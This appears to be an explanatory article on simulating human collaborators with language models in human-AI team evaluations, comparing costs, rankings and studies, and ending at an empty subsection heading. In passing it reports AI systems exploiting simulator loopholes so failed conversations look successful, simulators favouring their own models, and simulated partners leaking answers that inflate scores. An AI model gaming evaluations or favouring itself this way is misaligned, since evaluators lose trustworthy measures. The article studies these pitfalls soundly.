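# Simulating human collaborators with language models in evaluations of human-AI teams

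## What a team evaluation is and where a simulated partner comes in

Most tests of AI systems score how well the system answers a question or does a task without a person's involvement. A team evaluation scores what a person and an AI system achieve when they work on a task together, so it measures how useful the system is to someone who uses it. These evaluations are expensive and slow because they need human participants. Many researchers therefore replace the person with a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text, like those behind today's chatbots), which converses with the AI system under test. They disagree about how far the resulting scores hold for real people.

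### Centaur evaluations

In *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) use the term "centaur evaluation" for a test in which humans and AI solve tasks together. They mainly argue that, because benchmarks direct research, testing machines alone pushes developers to build machines that replace people, while testing teams would encourage them to build ones that help people. They add that team tests directly measure qualities such as interpretability and helpfulness, and can be harder and more realistic than existing tests.

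There is also evidence that solo scores are a poor guide to team scores. *ChatBench*, a dataset from Microsoft researchers, covers 396 questions answered by AI alone, by users alone and by users with AI, and includes 7,336 conversations between users and two language models. How accurate the AI was alone did not predict how accurate people were when working with it, and the differences were significant in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Bansal and colleagues in which a more accurate AI could make the team worse, because people struggled to predict what a highly complex model would do. The paper also points out that safety researchers already run a kind of team evaluation when they test whether a model helps somebody design a bioweapon.

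The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's project page, *AI should not be an imitation game*, lists three required parts of a team evaluation. The human part specifies who participates and what training they may have. The interface determines what the person and the model can see and do, and how they submit their work. Scoring determines how outcomes count, and may also cover the process and the resources used, including budgets of time and tokens (the chunks of text that a language model reads and writes). Organisers may also keep transcripts to help them find out why a team failed.

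The lab summarises a result with a production function, the device economists use to relate a firm's inputs to its output:

Y = fᵢ(K, L)

Here K (capital) is the token or compute budget, L (labour) is minutes of human time, and Y is the team's performance with model i. Setting one input to zero gives the baselines, which are the human-only score fᵢ(0, L) and the AI-only score fᵢ(K, 0). The team score is fᵢ(K, L). The lab also asks for the marginal value of each input, the change in performance from one more minute of human time (∂fᵢ/∂L) or one more token (∂fᵢ/∂K).

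### The three scores, with an example

In an invented example, an insurance clerk must approve or refuse each of 100 claims, and a panel of experts has already settled the right answers. Working alone for five minutes per claim, the clerk decides 70 correctly. The AI alone decides 80 correctly. With the AI's advice and the same five minutes, the clerk decides 86 correctly, which is 16 more than the clerk alone and 6 more than the AI alone. If ten minutes per claim raise the team's score to 88, the extra 500 minutes of work produce two more correct decisions, or one for every 250 minutes.

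The team in this example shows complementarity, which means it scores higher than both the human alone and the AI alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats complementarity as a yes-or-no property of an interaction on a given task and dataset. If the team had scored 75, the AI would still have helped the clerk, but the insurer would have got better results from the AI alone. A report that gave only the human-only and team scores would not show this.

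Real teams often fall short of complementarity. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), drawing on work by Vaccaro and colleagues, reports that human-AI teams frequently do worse than a member acting alone, and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports that the AI alone performs much better than the team in most empirical studies. The balance of skill between the two members matters. In an experiment in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), the people and AI systems had comparable accuracy and could correct each other's mistakes, and the teams did better than either member alone on every task.

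*CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) reports all three scores for programming, from tests of 45 expert users and five language models. The models alone passed 0.67% of the time, the people alone 18.89%, and the people with AI 31.11%. But Luo and colleagues designed the problems to be hard for either people or models working alone. They kept a problem template only if a widely used commercial model solved at most 5% of 20 versions of it and no leading model solved more than 10% of 10 versions. The figures therefore show that complementarity is possible on problems chosen for it, but they are little evidence of how common it is in ordinary work.

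### The simulated-user loop

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab lists simulated humans as one option for the human part of a centaur evaluation, alongside crowd workers and participants whom a competing team brings. On the same page, the lab says centaur evaluations are still rare partly because widely trusted "human simulators" are lacking. Such simulators would make prototypes cheaper, but the lab expects a large gap between simulation and reality. A language model in the human role also uses tokens but no human minutes, so L has no obvious value. This is one reason for the objection that simulation defeats the purpose of a centaur evaluation.

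The mechanics are simple. *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues* (Li, Lipton and colleagues, 2016) presents a rule-based simulator for booking cinema tickets that makes nearly every step explicit. Benchmarks with language models have the same basic structure. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them in detail, τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents for airlines and shops.

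1. The simulator receives a goal that the system under test cannot see. In the cinema simulator the goal consists of constraints the user knows, such as the film, the date and the number of people, and of blanks that the user wants the system to fill.
2. A prompt tells the language model to act as the person with that goal. In τ-bench it is an instruction in plain language that sets out what a customer wants and on what conditions. The cinema simulator, which predates such models, used hand-written rules at this point.
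3. The simulator writes the user's turn, on the basis of the goal and the conversation so far.
4. The system under test takes its turn. It may ask a question, look something up or change a record in a database. Steps 3 and 4 then repeat.
5. A stop signal ends the conversation. In the cinema simulator this happens when the system declares the task complete or when the conversation exceeds a maximum number of turns. With a language model, the designer can also ask the simulator to write an agreed closing phrase once it is satisfied.
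6. A program scores the outcome. The cinema system succeeds if it has answered all the user's questions and booked the right tickets within the turn limit. The τ-bench program compares the final state of the database with the expected one.

Even the last step involves judgement. When no film met the user's constraints and the system correctly reported this, Li and colleagues counted the conversation as a failure because the system had booked no ticket. They conceded that one could argue it was a success.

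### What the simulator does

Zhou and colleagues separate two roles that a simulator can play. It can produce the user's turns in the conversation, and it can rate the interaction afterwards, as a customer does in a satisfaction survey. An evaluation may use a simulator for only one of these. τ-bench, for example, uses a language model to produce the user's turns and a fixed rule to compute the score. A model that writes believable complaints may still be a poor judge of whether a customer would come back, so each role needs its own comparison with people.

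A simulated clerk in a team evaluation has to contribute to the work, whereas a simulated cinema-goer mostly has to have a goal and recognise whether it was met. The clerk's skill and its trust in the AI therefore directly affect the team score. This table illustrates the effect with invented figures for the insurance example. In every row, the AI gives the same answers, which are right on 80 of the 100 claims and wrong on 20. Each claim has only two possible answers, so overturning a wrong one makes it right.

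| Partner | AI errors corrected (of 20) | Right answers overturned (of 80) | Team score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human clerk | 10 | 4 | 86 |
| A partner who accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| A partner who distrusts the AI | 5 | 12 | 73 |
| A simulated partner who knows too much | 16 | 2 | 94 |

The partner who accepts everything shows overreliance, which means accepting AI advice that is wrong, while the distrustful partner shows underreliance, which means rejecting good advice. The result in the last row could come from leakage, in which the simulated partner supplies answers or hidden task information that a real partner would not have or would not volunteer. An evaluator who saw only the 94 would credit the AI with eight correct decisions that no real clerk would have reached with it. This difference between results with simulated partners and results with people is called the sim-to-real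 gap, a term borrowed from robotics, where a robot trained in simulation may fail in the real world.

Researchers obtain simulators in two main ways. A role-played simulator is a general assistant model prompted to act as a user. A fine-tuned simulator is a model trained further on what real users wrote, so that it produces user turns. *ChatBench* fine-tuned a simulator on part of its own conversations and found that this improved the simulator's estimates of how accurate people would be with each AI. The reason for the extra training is that developers train assistants to be helpful, thorough and polite, and a real customer may be none of these.

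Either kind can also receive a description of a person to act out, including their traits, background and habits. This is called persona conditioning. For instance, *Simulating User Diversity in Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems using Large Language Models* (2025) uses a template to build detailed user profiles.

### From hand-written rules to language models

Simulated users are older than today's language models. Researchers first used them to train spoken dialogue systems, such as telephone services that book flights or look up timetables. Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues (2006) explain in *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques* that researchers wanted these systems to learn by trial and error when to ask, when to confirm and when to let the caller lead. One group was working with about 10^87 possible dialogue states, while the available collections typically held around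 a thousand annotated conversations. Real callers could never cover that many states, but a simulated caller could generate as many conversations as the system needed to learn.

The earliest simulated callers followed fixed rules, so they behaved the same way every time. In 1997 Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini proposed a statistical model that learned from recorded dialogues. It estimated P(user action | last system action), the probability of each possible caller action given only what the system had just done. A reply might fit the question just asked, but the model did not account for earlier turns or give the caller a goal. In the survey's example, a simulated caller says he is flying from New York and then gives New York as his destination.

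Levin, Eckert and Pieraccini later allowed only sensible pairs of question and answer, but their simulated caller still had no fixed goal and could change its mind or repeat itself endlessly. Scheffler and Young gave the caller a goal that stayed the same throughout a conversation. They also mapped out every path a conversation could take in advance, which took a lot of manual work for each new subject. Pietquin made the probabilities of the caller's responses depend on a goal and a memory of what the caller had already said. Schatzmann and Young then kept what the caller still had to say in a stack called an agenda, adding and removing items as the conversation went on. Li and colleagues built their cinema simulator on that design.

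Better simulators did not settle whether a system that did well with a simulated caller would do well with a real one. In *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*, Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues trained flight-booking strategies on three simulators of increasing sophistication. A strategy earned points for each booking detail it obtained and confirmed, and lost one point for each action it took. The strategy trained on the crudest simulator scored 129.9 on that same simulator, well above the 108.2 that the best hand-built system scored in recorded calls with real users. On the most sophisticated simulator it scored 62.9. Strategies trained on the better simulators also did well on the crude one. No live callers tried the learned strategies, so the experiment could not show which simulator was most like people, but it did show that testing a system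 on the simulator that trained it can greatly overstate its performance. Li and colleagues later warned that a system can also learn to exploit loopholes in a data-driven simulator, making failed conversations look successful. The 2018 survey *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* calls the gap between simulators and humans the major limitation of training dialogue systems on simulators.

Language models changed how simulated users are built and what they are used for. *Large Language Models as User-Agents for Evaluating Task-Oriented-Dialogue Systems* (2024) describes this change. In the statistical period, researchers rarely used simulators to test systems because good, natural replies were scarce. Later simulators, built by fine-tuning language models such as T5 on annotated dialogues, wrote more fluently but were hard to adapt to new subjects. A large general model needs no such training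 for each task, and creating a new simulated user can now require only a new prompt. Fluency no longer limits the method much. It is harder to meet an older requirement from Schatzmann and colleagues that simulated users be as diverse as the real population and that each stay consistent in expertise, cooperativeness and patience throughout a conversation.

### Three positions

Proponents of replacing human participants argue that simulated partners make experiments cheap and repeatable, and that simulation "does not need to be perfect to be useful" (*The Indispensable Role of User Simulation in the Pursuit of AGI*, 2025). Opponents answer that a team score is meant to show what people can do with an AI system, which only tests with people can confirm. Kulveit et al. and Zhou et al. favour using simulated partners for broad comparisons and early design work, and real participants to check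 conclusions that concern real users.

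## The case for replacing human participants

Proponents of simulated partners argue that without them, most versions of most AI systems would realistically get no team test at all. They do not usually claim that a language model is as good as a person. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) explain the choice from a benchmark builder's perspective in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*. They work at UCLA and at Arena, a company that ranks AI models by users' votes, and they drew on 442,516 real sessions. They still want simulators because recruiting real users for every evaluation is costly and makes comparisons hard to repeat. Recorded sessions cannot replace live users, because once a new system answers differently from the old one, the recorded user's next message may no longer fit.

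### What people cost

For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) paid crowd workers $20 an hour to hold 909 conversations with AI assistants, 450 about mathematics problems and 459 about pieces of writing. The conversations cost around $10,000 in total, or $11 each. They estimate that their simulators cost less than 3% as much.

How much a simulator saves depends on the task. The illustration below uses 495 sessions, as in the τ-bench study by Zhou and colleagues, where three people attempted each of 165 tasks. The wages and session lengths are assumptions, and the totals exclude recruitment, platform fees and discarded sessions.

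| | Short everyday task | Long expert task |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a session | 10 minutes | 4 hours |
| Hourly wage | $12 | $100 |
| Wages per session | $2 | $400 |
| Working time for 495 sessions | 82.5 hours | 1,980 hours |
| Wages per system tested | $990 | $198,000 |
| Wages for 18 systems | $17,820 | $3,564,000 |

Dou and colleagues went on to use their best simulators to compare eighteen assistants. Most laboratories could afford human participants at $990 per system, but only rarely at $198,000. The expert sessions would also take about a year of one expert's working time, while simulated sessions can run side by side. Simulators would therefore save the most on long tasks and tasks that require experts. Those are also the tasks on which simulators have been tested least, since both of these studies used crowd workers on tasks that take minutes.

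### The same partner for every version

A study with people is hard to repeat because the second group of participants differs from the first. In *SimulatorArena*, 34 pairs of people worked on the same mathematics problem with the same assistant, and in 35.3% of the pairs one person reached the right answer and the other did not. If different people test two assistants, some of the difference in scores comes from the people. One person cannot fairly test both assistants on the same task either, because after solving the problem with one, they already know the solution when they try the other.

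A simulated partner can start each attempt with the same goal, the same background and no memory of earlier ones. *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) credits this control with making experiments reproducible. A developer who changes a system every week can rerun the whole test after each change.

Exact repeatability requires the evaluator to keep the same simulator model, but a company may change or withdraw a model that outsiders can reach only through its servers. Even with the same model, only the starting conditions repeat, because the conversations diverge as soon as two of the systems being tested reply differently.

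### Unsafe systems and rare situations

Some systems should be tested before the public uses them. An agent that can spend money or delete files may do damage while its makers are still finding its faults. *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) provides a sandbox in which agents search fixed databases and work with a simulated person, so a bad decision affects nobody. The argument also applies to conversation. *EIBench* (2026) tests how well models manage a person's emotions by using simulated users, so a clumsy reply does not hurt anyone in distress.

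Simulation also lets an evaluator create situations that seldom occur. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues altered the instructions of their simulated users in ten ways. Some users approved broken work, some switched language after the first message, and others stayed dissatisfied whatever the agent did. They wanted to check whether existing measures of simulator quality would detect the changes, but developers can use the same technique to test an assistant with as many difficult users as they want. But the rarer a situation is, the fewer real cases there are for checking whether people would behave as the simulator does.

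### Ranking systems and estimating their scores

A developer often needs to know only which of several systems is best. Suppose that three assistants are tested, and their teams score 60, 66 and 71 with human partners but 75, 80 and 84 with simulated ones. Every simulated score is at least 13 points too high, but the ranking is correct. A simulator that inflates all scores by about the same amount can therefore help choose an assistant for an insurance clerk, even though it can't predict how many claims the clerk will get right.

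Researchers often measure agreement between two rankings with Kendall's τ. Taking every possible pair of systems, they count the pairs that both rankings put in the same order (C) and the pairs that they put in opposite orders (D). If there are no ties,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0.

Research on search engines offers some support for the argument. *SimEval-IR* (2026) compared simulators' rankings of ten search systems with rankings based on relevance judgments. Three simulators that used the relevance of each result reached an agreement of at least 0.77 on all four datasets. One that used only a result's position on the page did no better than chance on three of them. So a quite crude simulator can still rank systems, provided it responds to the quality of their results.

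It is harder to rank systems correctly with simulated users when the systems are similar in quality. When *AutoSim* (2026) compared only the six search systems closest in quality, agreement with the official ranking was 0.33 on the 2023 data and 0.87 on the 2024 data. If there were no ties, five of the fifteen pairs were in the wrong order in 2023 and one in 2024. *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems* (2025) also found that a language-model simulator's rankings generally matched users' satisfaction when the recommenders shared one architecture, but were less reliable for a more varied set. Simulation is therefore better suited to developers testing successive versions of one product than to buyers comparing rival products.

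The argument for replacing human participants fails if the simulator's errors favour particular systems. *EIBench* had people choose between pairs of anonymous models and compared the resulting ranking with those from two simulators. The Spearman correlations were 0.82 and 0.70, where 1 means an identical order. But each simulator gave a higher score to its own model. When Zhou, Hsu and colleagues told simulated users to excuse one agent's mistakes, the agents' ranks shifted, and none of the three existing sets of measures they tested detected the bias.

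The comparison of six simulators also gives proponents some support. The simulator whose ranking of agents came closest to the reference ranking was not the one that behaved most like real users, which suggests that ranking well and imitating people well are partly separate skills. However, the reference ranking relied on a language model's interpretation of real users' reactions, and the same model interpreted the simulated reactions.

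Simulation has a further limit in team evaluations, because complementarity depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. If the AI alone scores 80 and a real team scores 75, a simulator that adds eight points to every team's score still ranks the teams correctly, but it puts this team at 83, so the team wrongly appears to outperform the AI alone.

### The wider argument from social science

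Social scientists are debating a broader version of the same question. In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers could use data from language models as if it came from human subjects. Erik Brynjolfsson, a co-author, also co-wrote the proposal for centaur evaluations. Their most striking evidence is a study by Hewitt and colleagues of 70 experiments on representative American samples. GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in the experiments' average effects, after an adjustment for measurement error, and lay forecasters predicted 84%.

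Anthis and colleagues name five obstacles to simulating human subjects and consider all of them tractable. Simulated subjects vary too little, misrepresent particular groups, favor pleasing answers too much, may reach humanlike answers in ways that people don't, and may fail in untested situations. They illustrate the first obstacle with a game in which a player asks for between 11 and 20 points and earns a bonus of 20 for asking for exactly one less than the opponent. People's choices vary widely around a median of 17, while language models almost always choose 19 or 20.

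Their recommendation is more cautious than the title suggests. They endorse using simulation now for pilot studies, which expose problems in a design before people take part, and for exploratory work, where a false lead does little harm. They would wait for progress on the five obstacles before running complete studies without people. Such studies could eventually include some that are impossible with human subjects, such as an experiment with a large-scale government policy.

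Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, tested whether a model can stand in for a particular individual. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours. The participants also completed surveys and a personality questionnaire, and played economic games for real money. The researchers then gave a language model one person's material and asked it to respond as that person, withholding the answers it had to predict. Two weeks later the participants responded again, which showed how consistent people are with themselves. These are the results in the paper's current revision, which uses Claude Opus 5.5:

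| Basis of the prediction | Survey answers matched | Correlation with personality traits | Average error in economic games (0–1 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Interview and surveys | 72.8% | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| The person, two weeks apart | 79.5% | 0.95 | 0.21 |

Demographics added almost nothing on the survey, since always picking the sample's most common answer would have matched 59.3% of answers, but the interviews added a good deal. Other writers often cite an accuracy of 85% from the paper's earlier version. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this was 85% of the rate at which people agreed with their own earlier answers. The equivalent for interview and surveys together is now about 92%. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments, or about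 $63,000 in all. That expense makes most sense if researchers can reuse the simulations for many questions.

### From survey answers to joint work

One objection is that a simulation may predict a person's opinions well and still be a poor substitute for that person at work. The last column of the table supports this objection. In the economic games, where people had to act and money was at stake, the richer material did not help, and no prompted simulation beat guessing that everyone would make the average choice. *Identity from the Outside* also points out that matching recorded answers does not show that a simulation can pass for the person in live interaction. The task GPT-4 did well with the 70 experiments is even less like joint work, because Hewitt and colleagues asked it to forecast how people would respond, whereas a simulated clerk has to decide for each claim whether to question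 the AI's advice.

Proponents can answer critics only by testing simulators in joint tasks. *Collaborative Gym* partly does this by including both a simulated and a real condition. An agent and a partner share a workspace, where either can act at any time, to plan a trip, write a paper's related-work section, or analyse data. In the simulated condition, GPT-4o plays the human and has information that the agent cannot see, such as a budget limit. GPT-4o can answer a question, give feedback, work on the task itself, wait or finish. In the real condition, 99 people with relevant expertise or a practical need took part in 150 sessions through a web application.

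Only one collaborative agent, also built on GPT-4o, appeared in both conditions. Shao and colleagues compared its results with those of an agent that worked alone. The quality scores run from 0 to 1 and cover only finished tasks.

| Task | Finished with simulated partner | Finished with people | Quality with simulated partner (agent alone) | How often people preferred the team's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
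| Travel planning | 73.5% | 100% | 0.667 (0.591) | 86% |
| Related work | 97.0% | 100% | 0.658 (0.583) | 66% |
| Data analysis | 89.1% | 100% | 0.434 (0.408) | 74% |

Collaboration did better than the agent alone with both real and simulated partners, but the simulated result depends on how unfinished tasks are scored. If they count as zero, the simulated team falls slightly behind the lone agent in travel planning (0.49 against 0.52) and data analysis (0.39 against 0.40). Real participants made sure that the work got done, whereas the simulated teams often hit a 30-step limit, so the simulated partner made the agent look less useful than it was. The experiment also tested only one agent with real participants, so it cannot show whether simulated partners rank agents as people do, and it has no score for people working alone.

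Simulated sessions failed in similar ways to real ones. Shao and colleagues sorted the failures in 150 simulated and 150 real sessions into 26 types, and the frequencies of these types in the two groups had a rank correlation of 0.803. Communication failures were the most common in both, affecting 80% of simulated sessions and 65% of real ones, followed by poor awareness of the state of the task and then poor planning. A developer could therefore have found the agent's three most common kinds of failure, in the right order, before recruiting anyone.

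## The case for keeping people as the participants

Shao and colleagues knew that their simulated sessions failed in much the same ways as real ones only because they had also tested the agent with people. For their next agent, they would have to repeat the check or assume that the similarity still held. Supporters of human participants start from this problem. Few of them reject simulation altogether, but they object when a simulated score serves as the evidence that a system helps people. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024), for instance, argues that language models can complement human participants but cannot replace them.

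### Past agreement and new systems

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) examines "validate-then-simulate", the practice of showing that a model's answers match people's in one setting, then using the model in a related setting where nobody has collected human data. The paper is about behavioural experiments, but the lack of human data may be a worse problem in AI evaluation, where the purpose is to test something new.

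1. An evaluator compares simulated clerks with real ones on two existing assistants, A and B, and finds that the team scores agree.
2. A company builds assistant C, and the evaluator wants to know how well clerks would work with it.
3. No clerk has used C. The evaluator knows how well the simulator imitates clerks who use A or B, but not how well it imitates clerks who use C.
4. The simulated score for C is therefore sound only if the agreement carries over from A and B to C.

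The evaluator's check of the simulator on A and B would carry over to C if clerks reacted to a given piece of advice in the same way whichever assistant gave it, and if C's advice resembled the advice used in the check. Suppose clerks have learned to double-check A and B whenever an answer contains a word like "probably". If C never uses such words, clerks lose that cue. They may then check everything, check nothing or find another cue, and the evaluator can't tell which from the sessions with A and B.

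A small average error does not solve the problem. Let e be the simulated team score minus the human team score for a given assistant. Then

simulated gain of C over A = real gain + (e for C − e for A)

If the simulator scores A's teams 3 points too low and C's teams 3 points too high, its average error is zero, but a real gain of 4 points from A to C looks like 10. Hullman and colleagues make the same point about regression, where a model's errors distort an estimate when they vary with the thing under study. They cite a demonstration by Egami and colleagues in which labels that were 90% accurate produced an estimate with a bias of roughly 30%, and 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

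They also report a comparison by Cui and colleagues covering 156 published experiments. Language models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant with people. An evaluation that used such a simulator would often find an improvement where real users show none.

The standard statistical way to generalise safely is to define the full set of cases, draw some at random and test those with human participants. An evaluator can do this with tasks, for example by drawing 100 claims from an archive of 10,000. The same method does not work for AI systems, because the next assistant is not a random draw from the previous ones. Direct evidence on new situations is also scarce. Of the 53 studies that Anthis and colleagues reviewed, only one compared models with people on novel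 scenarios. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) argues that simulation fails in principle once a scenario lies too far beyond the training data.

There is experimental evidence that people change their behaviour when a system improves. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, had 1,893 people try to reproduce a target image by writing prompts for an image generator. They randomly gave some participants DALL-E 2 and others its more capable successor, DALL-E 3, without telling them which. People with DALL-E 3 came closer to the target and wrote prompts that were 24% longer. The researchers then ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 3 to separate two sources of the gain. If Q(m, p) is the average similarity to the target when model m receives prompts p, and p₂ and p₃ are the prompts that users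 of each model wrote, then

Q(3, p₃) − Q(2, p₂) = [Q(3, p₂) − Q(2, p₂)] + [Q(3, p₃) − Q(3, p₂)]

The left-hand bracket, 0.0084, is the gain from giving the old prompts to the better model. The right-hand bracket, 0.0079, is the further gain from the prompts people wrote once they had the better model. An evaluator who assumed that people would keep writing the same prompts would have missed about half of the improvement.

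Unlike a recording, a simulator can adjust to each reply, but the experiment did not test whether it would adapt as people did. In a third group, GPT-4 rewrote each prompt without the participants' knowledge before DALL-E 3 received it, which reduced the gain by 58%. This is only weak evidence about simulators, because GPT-4 did not see the target image. The study also covers only one upgrade of one kind of tool.

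The argument from novelty is stronger for newer systems. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) concludes that simulations cannot currently replace human experiments, but that a match at group level may be informative for forecasts under conditions close to those already tested. A minor update to an assistant might meet that condition. A study with people also has to generalise, from its participants to other users, but its data at least come from people using the new system.

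### Predicting a choice and producing a session

Joint work is a series of choices, each of which depends on the earlier ones. A model can predict each next choice well and still produce an unrealistic series when it runs by itself. Psychologists have tested this on Centaur, a model that imitates participants in psychology experiments. Despite its name, Centaur is unrelated to centaur evaluations and involves no human-AI team.

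Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) built Centaur by fine-tuning Meta's language model Llama 3.1 on data from 160 experiments, in which more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices. For the tenth of participants held out for testing, Centaur typically gave their choices a probability of about 64%, against 56% for Llama without the fine-tuning (geometric means, converted from the reported log-likelihoods). It also predicted people better than Llama did in kinds of experiment missing from its training data, including one on logical reasoning. That counts against the argument from novelty, at least for prediction. But Binz and colleagues also make the stronger claim that Centaur can simulate behaviour "in any experiment expressible in natural language".

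Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested prediction and generation separately. For prediction, they showed the model all of a participant's choices so far and asked for the next one. For generation, they let the model play alone, seeing only its own earlier choices and their results.

One of their tasks shows why the difference matters. A player chooses repeatedly between two options, one of which pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%. The odds switch after 50 of the 100 rounds. Suppose a player notices and changes options once, in round 55. The rule "same choice as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But the rule never changes options when it plays by itself, so it can't reproduce the adaptation to the switch that the task was designed to measure.

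Centaur's results on the three tasks were as follows.

| Task | Predicting the next choice | Playing alone |
|---|---|---|
| Two options whose odds switch | Better than Llama | Switched less clearly than Llama, and in some runs not at all |
| Two options, with either one or six free choices | About as well as a specialised model | Did not explore more when it had six choices, as people do |
| Sorting cards by a hidden rule that changes | Worse than a specialised model | Made many more errors than people |

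The evidence is less clear-cut than the table suggests. In the task with switching odds, the comparison data came from a learning algorithm rather than from people. On the task with one or six free choices, Binz and colleagues had reported the opposite result, that Centaur explores much as people do. Binz and colleagues estimated how strongly each player favoured the less familiar option, while Namazova and colleagues counted how often players chose the better one. A simulator can therefore resemble people on one measure and not on another, so an evaluator should check it on the measure the evaluation will report.

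*Not Even Wrong* (2025) makes a different criticism of Centaur, that it models behaviour but leaves out cognition. This matters less for evaluation. As Namazova and colleagues point out, AlphaFold predicts protein structures without modelling how proteins fold, and a simulated participant could likewise be useful without explaining how people think.

Team evaluations should check simulators on complete sessions. Suppose a simulated clerk misses an error that a real clerk would have caught. The real clerk becomes warier while the simulated one keeps trusting the assistant, and their behavior differs more with every claim. A test in which the simulator writes only the next reply in a real clerk's transcript would hide this, because the simulator always continues from the real clerk's earlier replies instead of its own. Comparing whole sessions, as Shao and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

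### The people whose interests are at stake

In *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024) argue that replacing human participants with language models conflicts with the reasons for involving people at all. They reviewed sixteen proposals for doing so, including three commercial products. Fourteen cited speed or scale, eight cited cost, eight cited more diverse data and six cited protecting participants from harm. They accept that these are real concerns. They also expect that better models may overcome many technical faults, such as invented facts and outdated attitudes, but their objection would apply even to an accurate simulator.

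One reason to keep people as participants is that they have interests and some power to defend them. They can withhold data, drop out, complain or report misconduct to a regulator or a newspaper. With simulated participants, these powers pass to the developer or disappear. Agnew and colleagues find this especially troubling when developers simulate marginalised groups in the name of diversity, since research has often excluded or exploited these groups.

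Human participants can also point out what an evaluation's designer overlooked. Real clerks testing an assistant might say that it makes their work duller, or that the score ignores the time they spend explaining refusals to customers. The designer writes a simulated clerk's goals, so the simulation is unlikely to reveal that the designer chose the wrong ones.

Another reason to keep people as participants is that researchers can imagine being in their position, which is partly why they treat a participant's higher rating of one website as a preference. Agnew and colleagues describe this as the possibility of trading places, and doubt that it extends to a language model. The objection applies most directly when simulators rate their own satisfaction, and has less force when a program scores the work.

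The participation argument does not show that simulated scores are wrong. Many studies with people would also fail its standard, because a crowd worker who solves set problems for an hourly wage has almost no say in the research. The argument is therefore a better reason to let clerks help choose the tasks and measures than to hire more crowd workers. Agnew and colleagues also accept that some people may prefer not to take part, but they want developers to ask them first.

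### What an evaluation with people takes

*CentaurEval*, a programming benchmark by Luo and colleagues, suggests that evaluations with people are practical even for skilled work. Its 45 problem templates cover three levels of difficulty and three kinds of job: software development, machine learning and data science. The templates include vague requirements, diagrams and poorly documented old code, which are meant to make a model working alone fail, and tedious or unfamiliar components, which slow down a person working alone. Participants worked in a standard professional code editor that ran in a web browser, and hidden tests marked their programs automatically.

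Each of the 45 participants had up to an hour for each of four different tasks, two alone and two with GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot. Luo and colleagues rotated the tasks so that each appeared equally often with and without Copilot. Every participant contributed to both scores, which limited the effect of differences in skill.

| | Attempts | Passed | Pass rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
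| Best model alone (Claude Sonnet 4) | 450 | 3 | 0.67% | 0.23–1.94% |
| People alone | 90 | 17 | 18.89% | 12.1–28.2% |
| People with AI | 90 | 28 | 31.11% | 22.5–41.3% |

The intervals for people with and without AI overlap, but a paired test found that the difference was unlikely to be chance (p = 0.007). Nine of the eleven extra passes came on medium and hard tasks. Ninety attempts were enough to detect a gain of 12 percentage points from having an assistant, but they would rarely be enough to separate two good assistants whose teams differ by three or four points, a comparison developers often want to make.

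The recorded working time totals about 150 hours, which is an overestimate because every failed attempt counts as a full hour. At the $100 an hour assumed earlier for experts, wages would be at most $15,000. However, these participants were cheaper to recruit than most experts. All were East Asian computer science students or recent graduates who regularly used coding assistants, and Luo and colleagues warn that the results may not hold for professional developers.

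Critics can reply that nobody could repeat such a study for every model release. The *CentaurEval* participants worked with one of the models that Copilot offered in July 2025, and the paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML the following year. Luo and colleagues also concede that later models may solve some problems alone that once needed a person, so the 0.67% describes models from mid-2025. Anyone can rerun the model-only part automatically on the 450 published tasks, but measuring the team score requires new participants each time.

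Kulveit and colleagues agree that most versions of a model do not need a test with people, and would reserve such tests mainly for systems close to release. They expect shared platforms and commercial recruitment, which already serves clinical trials, to reduce the cost. A repeat can also be smaller than the original study. The human-only score does not depend on the model, so if the tasks stay the same and the new participants are comparable, repeating *CentaurEval* would require only the 90 team attempts, which took at most 70 hours in the original.

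That is still too slow for a developer who changes a system every week. The developer could use the argument from novelty to decide which versions to test with people. Earlier results can suffice for a small fix that barely changes the conversation, but an assistant that explains its answers differently, or starts acting without asking, needs new sessions with people.

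## The case for simulating widely and checking a sample with people

A developer who can't afford a full human study for each version of a system can have simulated partners attempt every task and people attempt a subset, then make only those claims about real users that the results with people support. The simulated sessions help find faults across far more situations than people could cover. With suitable statistics, they can also make the estimate of the system's score with people more precise, though often by less than one would expect from the number of sessions.

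### Choosing and reporting the subset

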